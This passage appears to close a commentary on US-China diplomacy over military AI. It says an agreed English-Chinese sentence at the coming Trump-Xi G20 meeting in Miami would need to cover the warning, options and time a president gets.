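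Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December. If they publish a sentence on military AI that matches in English and Chinese, that will show they have an agreement. To deal with the three cases above, the sentence would also have to cover the warning, options and time a president gets.
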